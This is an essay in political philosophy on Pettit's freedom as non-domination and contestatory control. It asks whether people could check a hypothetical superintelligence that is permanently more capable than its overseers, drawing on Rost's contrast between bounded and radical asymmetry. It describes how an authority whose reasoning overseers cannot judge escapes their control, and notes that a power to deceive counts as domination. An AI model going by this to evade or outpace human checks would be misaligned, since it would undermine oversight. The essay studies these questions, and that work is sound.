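# Non-domination and contestatory control when one party is permanently more capable than those who must check it

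## Freedom as non-domination

Republican political theory holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, and that a government lacks such power only if its subjects can effectively contest what it does. To contest a decision, people must notice it, judge it and challenge it, so it is an open question whether they could remain free under an authority that was permanently better than them at all three.

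Philosophers have recently raised this question about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. They draw on republican theory, which comes from a much older tradition of thought and is unrelated to any modern party. The tradition runs from the Roman republic through Machiavelli to the English, American and French revolutions. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century. Pettit gave the revived theory its best-known form in *Republicanism* (1997) and has revised it several times since.

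Modern discussions of liberty usually start from Isaiah Berlin's contrast between negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, and positive freedom, or self-mastery. In *Sommario per punti*, a point-by-point summary of his own book, Pettit (2000) begins by arguing that there is a third ideal, freedom as non-domination. Like negative freedom, it concerns what other people might do to you, but their power to do it counts against your freedom even if they never use it.

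### The kind master

In Rome, the opposite of a free person (*liber*) was a slave (*servus*), someone with a master (*dominus*), whether kind or cruel. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the modern idea to the Roman name for this relationship, *dominatio*. A slave with a kind master might go for years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but she could do as she liked only because he allowed it, and he could stop allowing it at any time. A free citizen who did the same things needed nobody's permission.

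Legal slavery is the extreme case, but domination also takes milder forms. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes a husband whose law or culture gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who may fire staff at will. Either may be entirely benevolent, and may even wish not to have the power, but the wife and the employee still depend on that goodwill lasting. A review in Prospect recounts a literary example, Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald denies her nothing but still has power over her.

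Pettit's argument for calling these people unfree, even though nobody is stopping them from doing anything, extends one of Berlin's. Thomas Hobbes had held that an obstacle takes away your freedom only if it blocks something you want to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so freedom must require that all the doors be open, including the ones you have no wish to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them whenever he pleases. You get through only because he lets you, so he has what Pettit calls standby control over your choice. If the prisoner cannot become free by adjusting his wishes, it would be odd if you could become free by charming the doorkeeper. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit's remark that nobody gets free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping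 them sweet".

A follower of Berlin can resist the parallel by replying that charming the doorkeeper makes a shut door less likely, and that freedom consists in having open doors. Whether unused power should count as a loss of freedom is still in dispute. But the argument does show that anyone who says it should not must accept that a slave can gain freedom through her own skill at flattery.

### What the definition covers

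Pettit's 1997 definition has three clauses. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so "on an arbitrary basis";
3. its interference would affect "certain choices" that are open to the other.

Pettit (2010), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, a translation of his 1996 essay "Freedom as Antipower", explains an earlier version of these clauses. The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use. A crowd that could bully someone only if it got organised has a merely virtual power over them, just as a musically gifted person who has never touched a piano cannot yet play it. The essay has "with impunity and at will" in place of "on an arbitrary basis". Impunity means that the victim cannot fight back, that no authority will punish the interference, and that the interferer owes nobody an explanation. "At will" means that he can start whenever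 he likes, without waiting for some event to justify it. The words "certain choices" matter because domination is usually partial. An employer may dominate an employee at work and have no power over her at home. Domination therefore varies in how unchecked the power is and in how much of a person's life it covers.

The essay also lists resources that give one person power over another, including physical strength, money, political authority, technical advantage and access to information. Being the only doctor in the district can be enough. Pettit expected people to know, as a rule, whose power they were under, since everyone has an interest in finding out and such resources tend to be conspicuous. He also observed that manipulation normally goes on in secret. His expectation seems to fit physical strength and money better than it fits an informational advantage, which may be invisible to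 the people who lack it.

What counts as interference? The essay required a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's situation of choice worse. That rules out accidents, and it rules out ordinary bribes and rewards. It lets in some omissions, such as a pharmacist's refusal, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. The 2026 restatement is tidier. Pettit starts from a choice between options X, Y and Z, which exclude one another, cover all the possibilities, and are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes in that choice by doing any of the following:

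- removing an option, by force or by something like control of the agenda;
- replacing an option, typically by attaching a penalty, so that the person can no longer choose X but only X with a cost;
- misrepresenting an option, by deceiving the person or by manipulating how they perceive or understand it;
- credibly threatening to do one of these things.

Domination is subjection to another agent's power to interfere in this sense at will, or more or less at will. Suppose your employer could fire you for speaking out for or against the government, but lets you say what you like at election time. In Pettit's terms, you have latitude of speech but not liberty of speech, because what you can say ultimately depends on your employer's will. You can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over them learns that they were less free than they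 had supposed. The employer, however, has to know about his power to dominate you, since an agent unaware of having the means to interfere is not, strictly, able to use them.

Because the list includes misrepresentation, a power to deceive counts as a power to dominate, just as a power to imprison does. A party with no police or weapons could therefore dominate people if it could shape their beliefs about their options whenever it chose.

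### Arbitrary power and controlled interference

Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, to mean roughly "unchecked". This has caused a good deal of confusion, because in everyday English an arbitrary decision is a bad one, made without good reason. His definition refers to an arbitrary power of interference, not a power of arbitrary interference, so a master who rules his slaves wisely and fairly every day of his life still has arbitrary power over them. Whether a power is arbitrary depends on what would stop its holder, not on the quality of the holder's decisions. Interference need not be wrong either. If you deliberately occupy the only telephone box to keep me from making a call, you interfere with me even if you have every right to be there.

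Pettit's 1997 book was less clear about this than his later work. It explained non-arbitrary interference as interference that is forced to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. A reader who stressed "interests" and overlooked "forced" could conclude that a power stops being arbitrary once it reliably serves people well. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Frank Lovett argued against Pettit that arbitrariness should be a procedural notion rather than a substantive one. Roughly, it should depend on whether effective rules constrain the power, not on whose interests the power serves. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had stopped using the word "arbitrary". According to Guillery's *Domination and enforcement*, the newer formula is that B dominates A to the extent that B has a power, not controlled by A, to interfere in A's choice.

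"Uncontrolled" is a better word, because it prompts us to ask who does the controlling. It also allows for interference that leaves a person as free as before, which "non-interference" theories cannot. In Pettit's example, a drinker who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. That evening he asks for the key, and she refuses. She has interfered by removing one of his options, but she does not dominate him, because she acted on terms that he set.

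Simpson points out that the friend does dominate him if she instead keeps the key because he annoys her, or because she has decided for herself that he would be better off sober, even if he gets it back at the same hour. In that case, the limit on her conduct is internal to her. Simpson quotes Pettit's principle that "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others". Her conscience is not enough either, because she may act against it. Preventing domination requires an external check that removes the powerful party's option to interfere, replaces it with one that has worse consequences for that party, or keeps the party from seeing it as an option.

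Suppose the twenty-four hours pass and the friend keeps the key. If the drinker can do nothing about it, he was relying on her good character from the start and never controlled the arrangement. The example works because we assume that he could break the lock, complain to mutual friends, or at least tell that a day has gone by. These assumptions are harmless between two friends of ordinary abilities, but calling the arrangement "control" depends mostly on them, and they have to hold wherever the word applies. Republicans also disagree about whether the affected person must have the control herself, directly or indirectly, or whether allies and well-designed laws can provide it for her.

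### The free person

On Pettit's account, domination in a single choice may always be somewhat bad, but it becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to live a full life in their society. He does not ask for protection against every power in every choice, which nobody could have. The basic liberties he names are freedom of thought and religion, speech and association, movement, owning and trading property, and changing one's job. The list varies with culture and technology, and would have been different in ancient Rome. In every society, though, people must be able to exercise these choices all at the same time, which excludes driving on whichever side of the road one likes. The choices must also remain worthwhile when many people exercise them, which excludes addressing a meeting whenever one likes, since nobody would enjoy speaking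 while everyone else was speaking too. Laws and customs, such as traffic rules and rules of debate, turn these activities into liberties that people can share.

To be a free person is to have adequate and equal security in the basic liberties. Equality is part of the ideal, and Pettit quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide what is adequate. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from someone's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a brave slave who stares down her master still fails it, and a timid person can pass despite cringing before neighbours who have no power over him.

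Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, doubts that a threshold such as the eyeball test can deliver equality. Suppose a full-time worker and a casual worker both have enough legal protection to pass the test, but the full-time worker has more. The casual worker's status still seems more dominated. The objection seems sound, but it suggests only that the test sets a minimum and that equal standing requires more.

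The test is also quite tolerant of other inequalities, and this matters for any question about superior ability. Some people may travel by private plane, or have the ear of the newspapers, without anyone else having to defer to them. Pettit adds that the law need not supply every safeguard. Social norms, or the prospect of being snubbed, may be enough to keep a rich neighbour from throwing his weight about. So being richer, cleverer or better informed than other people does not amount to dominating them. It does so when the advantage brings a power to interfere that they cannot check. (A safeguard that consists in the threat of being snubbed does presuppose a neighbour who would mind.)

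### Two strategies against domination

Private parties such as husbands, employers and companies can dominate people, and so can the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the traditional Latin names, *dominium* for private domination and *imperium* for domination by the state. Southwood notes that Pettit calls a society just if its citizens do not dominate one another, and a state legitimate if it does not dominate its citizens. A benign despot might therefore achieve justice without legitimacy.

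*Republicanism* describes two ways of freeing people from domination, one of which Pettit called reciprocal power. It evens out the two parties' resources until the weaker can fend off the stronger, or at least retaliate hard enough to deter him. An example from Simpson shows both its appeal and its limits, although he uses it for another purpose. A strong young Dalit, a man at the bottom of the Indian caste order, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He carries a knife and can handle any lone attacker, so no villager acting alone can assault him at will, but two together could.

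Reciprocal power thus requires the parties to be close enough in strength that a knife, a trade union or a transfer of money can close the gap. Hobbes thought human beings were naturally this close, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or in league with others. Guillery makes the related point that people within the normal range of physical powers can all interfere with one another if they live side by side without a state. Pettit's reservation was that a power to retaliate is itself a power to interfere, and if nobody checks it, a balance of threats leaves each side dominating the other to some degree.

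Pettit preferred the other strategy, constitutional provision. Here a third party, normally the state with its laws and courts, takes away the stronger party's power to interfere at will and punishes him if he tries. The weaker party no longer needs to be as powerful as the stronger one. A tenant can be poor, frail and ignorant of the law and still be secure against her landlord, provided that a court will hear her case and the landlord has to obey the court. The strategy assumes that the third party is strong enough to restrain the stronger one. This new power could itself dominate both landlord and tenant, and Pettit takes up the old question of who will guard people against their guardian.

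As Simpson explains, Pettit's answer is that the people must control the state, in the last resort through their readiness to resist it. Guillery doubts that this removes the difficulty. He argues that to do better than a stateless society of well-meaning people, the state would have to give individuals control over potential dominators that did not depend on those dominators' willingness to go along, and he thinks no state can do this. Even if Pettit is right and Guillery is wrong, constitutional provision still relies on assumptions about relative strength. A tenant need not be strong enough to resist her landlord, but the state must be, and tenants and landlords together must be strong enough to resist the state.

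## Contestatory control and what it asks of those who contest

A state that protects tenants from their landlords has to coerce both. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that this coercion need not dominate anyone, provided that citizens share equally in controlling those who hold power. The claim depends on his definition of control, which requires more than having an effect on the government but less than giving it orders.

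### Influence, command and control

Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, quotes Pettit's definition of control. To control a result, you must influence the process that leads to it and use that influence to direct the process towards a suitable result. In Pettit's phrase, influence has to make "a designed difference". A thermostat gives you control over a room's temperature because turning it up makes the room warmer. If each turn changed the temperature at random, you would influence the temperature without controlling it. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, retells Pettit's example of someone who stands in a road junction waving his hands. He affects the traffic by causing chaos, whereas a police officer who does much the same thing there directs it.

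Political influence can also be chaotic. A riot may frighten ministers into changing a dozen policies, but the rioters, like the man at the junction, have no control unless the changes tend to answer their complaint.

If influence is not enough, the people could instead form a single will for the government to carry out. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, calls this the command approach and traces it to Rousseau. His main objection is that some citizens will almost certainly not share the supposed common will, and a state that obeys it will dominate them. Rousseau's answer was that people who lose a properly conducted vote discover that they were mistaken about the general will, which was theirs all along. Pettit sees no reason for the losers to believe this, and they will often have good reason to suspect that a faction has outvoted them.

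A majority's judgments can also be inconsistent even when each voter's are consistent. Suppose three citizens vote on whether a bridge is unsafe and whether unsafe bridges must close. The first says yes to both. The second thinks the bridge is unsafe but would leave unsafe bridges open with a warning sign. The third thinks unsafe bridges must close but that this one is safe. A majority therefore holds that the bridge is unsafe, and a majority holds that unsafe bridges must close, yet two of the three deny that both are true. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A government required to follow the majority on every question could receive orders that it cannot obey.

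Individual consent does no better. A veto for every citizen would paralyse the state, and agreeing once to a system of rule does not prevent domination under it. Pettit's example is the Roman slave contract. A foreigner might enter it more or less willingly in order to live in Rome, but it still made him a slave. A right to leave would help only if another state had to let you in and did not dominate its own citizens.

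Pettit's alternative lets the state have a will of its own but forces it to act within limits that citizens share equally in imposing. He models this on a variant of the alcohol-cabinet case, in which you give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only at a week's notice, so that you can't fly abroad on impulse. The state differs from the friend in three ways, and Pettit has a reply to each.

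- You never set the state up. But nobody imposed the system of states on you either, since it is a legacy of history that no one can now undo.
- The state has power over many people besides you. But if you demanded special control over it, you would be seeking the very power over others that you object to when they have it over you.
- You did not draft the terms. But the terms may still come from a system of influence to which everyone has equal access, and they may be terms that everyone is ready to accept.

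The argument depends mostly on the third reply. You set the terms for the friend yourself, but the limits on a state are yours only in the weak sense that you had the same chance as everyone else to shape them.

Pettit illustrates how such limits could arise by imagining a state run by a small committee. If its members could bargain as hard as they liked, each would push for whatever suited their own constituents. Suppose instead that they must defend every proposal with considerations that count from everyone's point of view, such as efficiency, privacy or fairness, and that anyone who argues only from their constituents' advantage faces ridicule. Everybody could then recognise the decisions as answering to relevant reasons. But the committee would still dominate the population, because nothing forces it to keep deciding this way. It stops dominating them only when other people can make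 it increasingly hard for the committee to do anything else, and when everyone has equal access to the means of doing so.

The familiar means he lists include competitive elections, limits on the influence of the rich, independent auditors, courts, a free press, street protest and a constitution that is hard to amend. No single body has the final say in this arrangement, which Pettit calls polycentric. In a paper on dispersing power, he defends it against the charges that it destroys sovereignty, undermines democratic control and causes gridlock by giving too many people a veto.

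### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, gives democracy two dimensions because a government can either miss a good policy or adopt a bad one. He judges policies by public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a society treats as relevant to public decisions even when they disagree about how much weight each deserves. A false negative is a failure to see a policy that public reasons support. A false positive is an unsupported policy that is adopted anyway, either because it suits a majority or because well-connected insiders can hide what they are doing.

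Elections guard against false negatives by making parties compete to find policies that people will endorse. The people act together in this role, as authors of law. Contestation guards against false positives by letting people act separately, as editors. Any person or group who thinks a decision serves a special interest can challenge it, with some prospect of getting it amended or struck out. A minority needs this second role because voting offers it little protection against a majority that can win again next time. Pettit finds the same division of labour in republican Rome, where the consuls took the initiative but had to win over the senate and avoid the tribunes' veto, and in James Harrington's seventeenth-century proposal that a small senate propose measures and a larger assembly accept or reject them.

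Pettit uses the comparison with a newspaper to distinguish three kinds of control. An editor has interventional control when she rejects or rewrites an article. She has inhibitory control when writers anticipate her objections and censor themselves. She has virtual control over the articles she prints unchanged, because she could have stepped in and is therefore as responsible for them as their writers are. Citizens can have all three kinds of control over their government. Like editors, they can also save themselves work by setting rules in advance that make objectionable submissions less likely.

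Most laws go unchallenged, so most of the control that people have over them must be virtual. Virtual control is also the easiest kind to assume people have when they don't. An editor who prints an article in a language she cannot read has no control over what it says, even though she was free to cut it. Her silence counts as approval only if she would have noticed a fault, and the same is true of citizens' silence about a law.

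Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, keeps the two-part structure and widens both parts. Electoral control becomes "selectional" control, which includes appointing impartial officials to posts such as running elections or compiling statistics, where having to seek votes would give them the wrong motives. On the contestatory side, people may protest for themselves, in the media, the courts or the streets, or through bodies that act on their behalf, such as non-governmental organisations, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies. Either form of protest can be active or on standby, with people ready to object if they see an abuse.

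### The conditions for control

In *Republicanism*, Pettit set three preconditions for people to be able to contest a decision.

1. There must be a basis for objecting. The authorities have to reach decisions by argument from considerations that others can examine, because a decision that results from bargaining can be contested only by those with something to bargain with.
2. There must be a channel through which people from every part of society can make the objection heard.
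3. There must be a forum that gives the objection a proper hearing and responds to it. This need not be a popular assembly, and for many complaints a tribunal away from public clamour will do better.

These preconditions concern particular complaints, while the later conditions, in *On the People's Terms*, concern the whole system by which people control a government. First, control must be individualised, meaning that each citizen has an equal share in it. Second, it must be unconditioned, meaning that it does not depend on the government's willingness to cooperate. A ruler who holds a referendum every month and always respects the result fails this condition if he could stop whenever he pleased. Pettit relies here on the people's readiness to resist, which meets the condition if the authorities know of it and would rather back down than face resistance. It seems to follow that a government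 that thinks its people too timid to resist is not under their control, however well it behaves. Third, control must be efficacious, meaning that it constrains the government enough that its remaining discretion does not give it the power to dominate.

Dzoba argues that Pettit's institutions fall short of these standards. An elected legislator has much more influence over the law than an ordinary voter, and electoral rules and the costs of seeking office keep many people from becoming legislators. Pettit also holds that power is positional, meaning that the value of your resources depends on how they compare with other people's. Dzoba concludes that equal access to influence does not guarantee that citizens can steer legislation as they want, and that they need resources to check legislators more directly. His objection concerns differences in office, not intelligence, but it applies to any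 standing advantage.

Since no control can remove all discretion, Pettit's tough-luck test is meant to determine when control is efficacious enough. Suppose the state raises taxes on people in your district, or makes a zoning decision that lowers the value of your house. If the decision reflected another agent's unchecked will, you would naturally resent it. But if the state is under adequate and equally shared control, Pettit says, you can regard the decision as you would a natural accident. The result was bad for you, but it came from a process that gave your claims the same consideration as everyone else's and might have gone your way. In the 2025 version, the test is whether people disappointed by a measure have reason to think that it was just tough luck.

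This test, like the eyeball test, depends on people's reasons, not their feelings. But "reason" could refer either to the evidence people have or to the facts. A skilful government might decide everything in favour of its friends and leave documents that make each decision look impartial. Its victims would then have every reason, on their evidence, to blame bad luck. Since people can be dominated without knowing it, Pettit presumably means the facts. On that reading, the deceived victims fail the test but cannot tell. To apply the test themselves, people would need a way to find out how their government really reached its decisions.

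### Must everyone accept the result?

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit adds to equal influence the requirement that each person be ready to accept the direction that people together impose on the state. Ingham points out that Pettit explicitly means what people are actually disposed to accept, not what they ought to accept. Pettit excludes zealots who want special treatment for their own religion or ethnic group, and expects that people willing to live on equal terms can meet the requirement. Ingham doubts this, because a fundamentalist Christian and a secular liberal, or a hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker, may all be willing to live as equals and still not agree on any direction of policy that they can all accept.

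He also argues that Pettit's model of democracy is not designed to deliver this. In the model, public argument gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may not adopt policies or use procedures that violate them. But a policy can comply with all these shared norms and still violate, for each citizen, some other norm that she accepts and her neighbours do not. So a government could, in principle, satisfy the model with policies that nobody accepts.

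Ingham shows with a small formal example how odd the results can be. He represents a norm by the set of policies that it permits. Suppose there are three possible policies, *x*, *y* and *z*, and four norms:

- efficiency, which permits all three;
- fair equality of opportunity, which permits *x* and *y*;
- John Rawls's difference principle (roughly, that inequalities must benefit the worst off), which permits only *x*;
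- meritocracy, which permits only *y*.

The government likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*, but it must obey any norm that both its citizens accept. Citizen 1 accepts efficiency and fair equality of opportunity throughout. Citizen 2 at first accepts those two norms and meritocracy. She later replaces meritocracy and fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle.

| | Acceptable to citizen 1 | Acceptable to citizen 2 | Permitted by shared norms | Government chooses |
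|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | *x* or *y* | only *y* | *x* or *y* | *x* |
| After | *x* or *y* | only *x* | *x*, *y* or *z* | *z* |

Citizen 2 used to object to *x* but now thinks it is the only acceptable policy. Because she changed her mind, the government drops *x* and adopts *z*, which she rejects. Ingham calls this perverse responsiveness. After the change, both citizens would accept *x* and both object to *z*, but they object to *z* on different grounds, so no shared norm rules it out. Ingham proves more generally that popular control, as Pettit models it, implies that either the government is sometimes perversely responsive or a single citizen's attitudes determine its policy.

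A defender of Pettit could dispute how the example counts norms. Anyone who accepts that only *x* will do is committed to the weaker claim that *z* will not do, which citizen 1 also accepts. If citizens count as accepting whatever their norms jointly imply, the two still share a norm against *z*, and the government must keep *x* or move to *y*. This reply answers the example, though not necessarily the theorem. But shared norms would then rule out only the policies that every citizen rejects, which leaves the government wide discretion.

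A better defence gives up the claim that people must accept the direction of policy. In the 2019 chapter, Pettit asks for constraints that everyone is ready to accept, and says that particular decisions need be acceptable only in the abstract, as decisions supported by considerations relevant to everyone. Ingham illustrates a lack of acceptance by comparison with a student who accepts the university's grading rules but not the grade her professor gave her. But if the rules actually constrain the professor, and an appeal board would correct a grade that broke them, the student can think her grade mistaken without thinking herself at the professor's mercy, which is all the tough-luck test requires.

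Ingham therefore seems right about the requirement as the 2012 book states it, but non-domination does not need one that strong. It does need the constraints to limit what a government can do. Pettit concedes that shared standards are often indeterminate, but replies that they still make an endless number of policies unthinkable. Where shared standards rule out little, an objector will have few agreed grounds to appeal to, and a government may do many things that most people dislike without breaking a rule that anyone could hold it to.

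### Five capacities

A constraint bites only if somebody can find out that the government has broken it and can do something about it. Pettit does not break contestation down any further than the conditions above, but they presuppose that people have, or can call on, at least five capacities:

1. noticing that someone has made a decision that affects them;
2. understanding what the decision does and how it bears on their interests;
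3. formulating an objection that others have reason to take seriously;
4. having a competent and independent judge assess the objection;
5. having the judge's finding enforced.

Pettit has used a condominium, a block of flats whose owners jointly run the building, as a small model of a democracy. Suppose the owners of sixty flats elect a committee to look after the building, and the committee signs a £600,000 contract for a new roof and charges each owner £10,000. One owner, a retired teacher, thinks something is wrong with the contract.

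She has certainly noticed the bill, but she might not have if the committee had spread the cost over ten years of service charges, and she could easily have missed its decision not to get a quote from a second firm. Institutions can do nearly all of this noticing for her. The rules may require the committee to announce any contract above a certain sum and publish its minutes, and an auditor can check the accounts. An owner who lives abroad and never opens her post is still fairly safe if someone competent is looking on her behalf.

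To understand the decision, she has to know whether the building needed a new roof. She knows nothing about roofs, but she can hire a surveyor, who tells her that repairs costing a fifth as much would last ten years. To decide whether to believe him, she can ask who else pays him, look at his previous work or get a second opinion, none of which requires her to become a surveyor. But he cannot tell her how much ten years matter to her. At eighty she may prefer the cheap repair, while a young couple on the top floor would rather have the new roof. An expert can supply the facts about an option, but her interests are partly hers to state, and an adviser who decided them for her would be replacing her judgement instead of assisting it.

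An objection has to give other people a reason to change the decision. "I can't afford it" may be true and still do little to persuade the other owners. It is harder for them to dismiss "The committee asked for one quotation when our rules require three", or the discovery that the roofing firm belongs to the chairman's brother. A lawyer or an owners' association can turn an owner's complaint into this form, but they need to know the committee's reasons, which is why Pettit's requirement of a basis for objecting matters here. If the committee never has to explain itself, even a good lawyer can only guess which of its reasons to attack.

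Next she takes the objection to a housing tribunal. Its members need not know as much about roofing as the committee's contractor does, since they can hear experts from both sides and appoint one of their own. But they must be independent of the committee and able to tell a good objection from a bad one more often than not. A tribunal that tossed a coin or upheld every complaint would still have a large influence on the committee. It would not give the owners control, just as a thermostat with random effects gives none, because what happened to a contract would not depend on whether anything was wrong with it.

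Finally, somebody must be able to make the committee comply, by cancelling the contract, stopping the payments or removing the members who refuse. The teacher does not need this power herself, because the state enforces the tribunal's decisions. Citizens who contest a law can rely only on other officials and, ultimately, on one another, so the condominium example makes enforcement look easier than it is for them.

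All five capacities have to work for a challenge to succeed. If each worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only about 59 per cent of bad decisions would be reversed. But Pettit's inhibitory control does not require every challenge to succeed, and a committee that expects to lose six times in ten may decide not to hire the chairman's brother in the first place. The committee does have to believe that all five capacities usually work. If it discovers that nobody reads the accounts, a fair tribunal will not deter it from hiding things in them.

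So institutions can provide almost all the skill and strength that people need to contest decisions. The owners do not need to be good at surveying, law or accountancy, let alone as good at them as the committee. They only need to say what matters to them and judge, at least roughly, which helpers to rely on. But their helpers, individually or together, must be as capable as the committee in whatever the dispute is about. This is easy to arrange in an ordinary city, where the people on the committee are no cleverer than the surveyors and judges who are not on it. It would be harder if the committee were permanently more capable than anyone the owners could find to help them.

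## Capability asymmetry: bounded, radical and permanent

A committee that runs a block of flats might have an advantage over the owners in knowledge, capability or power. It has more knowledge if it knows things they don't, such as what the roofer told its chairman. It is more capable if it is better than they are at finding things out, working out what follows and getting things done. It has more power if it can send them bills that they have to pay. These gaps often occur together, but each can exist without the others.

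### Knowledge, capability and power

A central banker knows far more about monetary policy than the legislators who question her, yet they can replace her. She need not be cleverer than they are, since a legislator who had spent thirty years at the bank instead of in politics might know just as much. Sharing information or teaching closes a gap in knowledge, but a gap in capability can remain however much is disclosed.

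A gifted auditor on her first day at a company knows less about its accounts than the clerk who has kept them for decades, but within a month she may find an error he never noticed. The owner, who has just inherited the company, may be slower than both of them and unable to read a balance sheet, but he can still dismiss them.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". He counted strength and prudence as natural power, so he treated capability as one kind of power. Republicans are concerned with a narrower kind, the power to interfere in other people's choices. For example, a chess champion has more natural power than her neighbours but, in the republican sense, no power over them.

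Hobbes's broader notion is still useful because it draws attention to where power comes from. Later in *Leviathan*, he describes a sovereign on whom the subjects have conferred "all their power and strength". The sovereign is no stronger by nature than they are, and if they all stopped obeying him, he would have only his own strength. A central bank's power likewise comes from a statute that legislators can amend. But nobody gave the auditor her talent, and nobody can take it away by law. A society can normally limit people's power while leaving their abilities alone. This works as long as the more capable party cannot use its ability to get the power back.

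### When overseers can no longer judge

According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, theories of government assume cognitive comparability, which he defines as "a rough parity of cognitive architecture between governors and governed". John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the reasons for it. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and somebody has to be able to check its record. Pettit's theory requires citizens to be able to tell when to object.

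The theories require that somebody can judge the ruler's performance, whatever sort of mind the ruler has, so "architecture" seems to be the wrong word. A person whose brain ran a thousand times faster than normal would still have a human architecture, but no parliament could keep up with her. People can easily check a pocket calculator, even though it has nothing like a human mind.

Rost's distinction between bounded and radical asymmetry fits this better, because it depends on what overseers can do. An asymmetry is bounded while they can still evaluate the stronger party independently, well enough to keep the ordinary checks working, and radical once they can't. He doesn't claim a sharp threshold between the two. The same difference in ability might be bounded for a parliament with fifty staff economists and radical for a town council with none. An asymmetry can also be bounded for one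 question and radical for another. Chess programs beat every human player, but anyone who knows the rules can see whether a program has made an illegal move. Even the best grandmaster, though, may need another program to judge whether a sacrifice was sound.

If radical asymmetry is defined as the kind that disables checks, then checks fail under it by definition. The substantive claim must be that a superintelligence's advantage would be radical. Rost answers a related charge, that a framework taken from democratic theory is bound to condemn an authority that surpasses all humans, by arguing that the framework is not rigged because it gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. That seems right, but those verdicts don't show how wide a gap must be before people lose the ability to judge.

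Rost also distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to assess an authority's reasoning. The reasoning is opaque if they lack the tools to see it, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even when shown. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing but required that they be warned of its limitations. The developer claimed the program's workings as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could inspect them. Yet the model was simple, and research that Rost cites found that it did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information.

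This example doesn't quite fit his definition, since people lacked permission to examine the reasoning, not the tools to do so. Reasoning can therefore be opaque because nobody knows how to read it or because somebody won't let others look. Rost treats opacity as an engineering problem, but better instruments would not have helped the defendant in *Loomis*.

Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible to humans. He argues that if its advantage comes from mental operations humans cannot perform, it would lose that advantage by reasoning only in ways humans can follow. This assumes too quickly that people cannot understand what they could not have thought of. Students follow proofs they could not have discovered, and a team can check an argument too long for any one member. Some reasoning may remain incomprehensible however it is explained or divided among checkers,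 but it is an open question whether a superintelligence would need such reasoning for the decisions people most want to contest. Rost accepts that if the obstacle is merely opacity, this failure of legitimacy is no longer structural.

### How overseers keep up with experts

Central banks are Rost's main example of a bounded asymmetry that institutions manage well. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term even when this causes inflation, so many countries leave monetary policy to an independent bank. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, and its leaders have to testify before the legislature. Politicians control appointments and occasionally change the bank's mandate.

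Legislators can check whether the central bank has hit its inflation target by reading a published figure. Judging the bank's excuse for a miss is harder. If the governor blames the price of oil, most legislators can't work out whether she is right. Their staff economists can, because they have had much the same training as the bank's economists. The legislature therefore knows less than the bank but can hire people who are just as capable. The governor can also be replaced, because other people could do her job.

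Rost points out that these checks can fail separately. A bank may reveal little in its minutes while its governor still faces searching questions and the threat of dismissal. Under a radical asymmetry, he expects all the checks to weaken together, since each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance. Legislators who could not tell good policy from bad might still be able to dismiss the governor, but their decisions would be more or less random.

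The European Commission, the unelected executive of the European Union, proposes laws and makes many detailed rules. Rost lists four checks on it:

- committees of experts from the member states examine its measures;
- the European Parliament can revoke powers that it has delegated;
- courts can review whether the Commission has exceeded its authority;
- the Council, which represents national governments, shares in making legislation.

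The experts must be able to evaluate a technical proposal, the judges to compare an act with the law that authorises it, and the ministers to see what their countries stand to lose. They all can, because the Commission recruits its officials from the same countries and professions as the people who check them.

Critics still find something like domination here, though they don't attribute it to the Commission's superior ability. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix, whom Rost cites, argue that the Union has plenty of institutional checks but too little political contestation. Rost's account of the "yellow card" procedure illustrates the weakness. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a proposal intrudes on national matters, the Commission must review the proposal, but it may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments reached the threshold for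 the first time, over a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the regulation, but it cited a lack of support in the Council and did not accept the parliaments' objection. The parliaments had understood the proposal well enough, but they had no power to veto it.

Rost's cases make it plausible that overseers must be able to judge for themselves, and the Commission's case suggests that this ability is not enough. These cases are weaker evidence about what happens as a capability gap grows, because neither the bank nor the Commission is much more capable than the people its overseers can call on.

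### What permanence adds

Many differences in ability already last a lifetime. Most people will never be as good at mathematics as a professional mathematician, however hard they work, but they are not at her mercy, because other mathematicians can check what she tells them. A permanent gap matters politically when one party is more capable than everyone who might check it, whether for themselves or for someone else.

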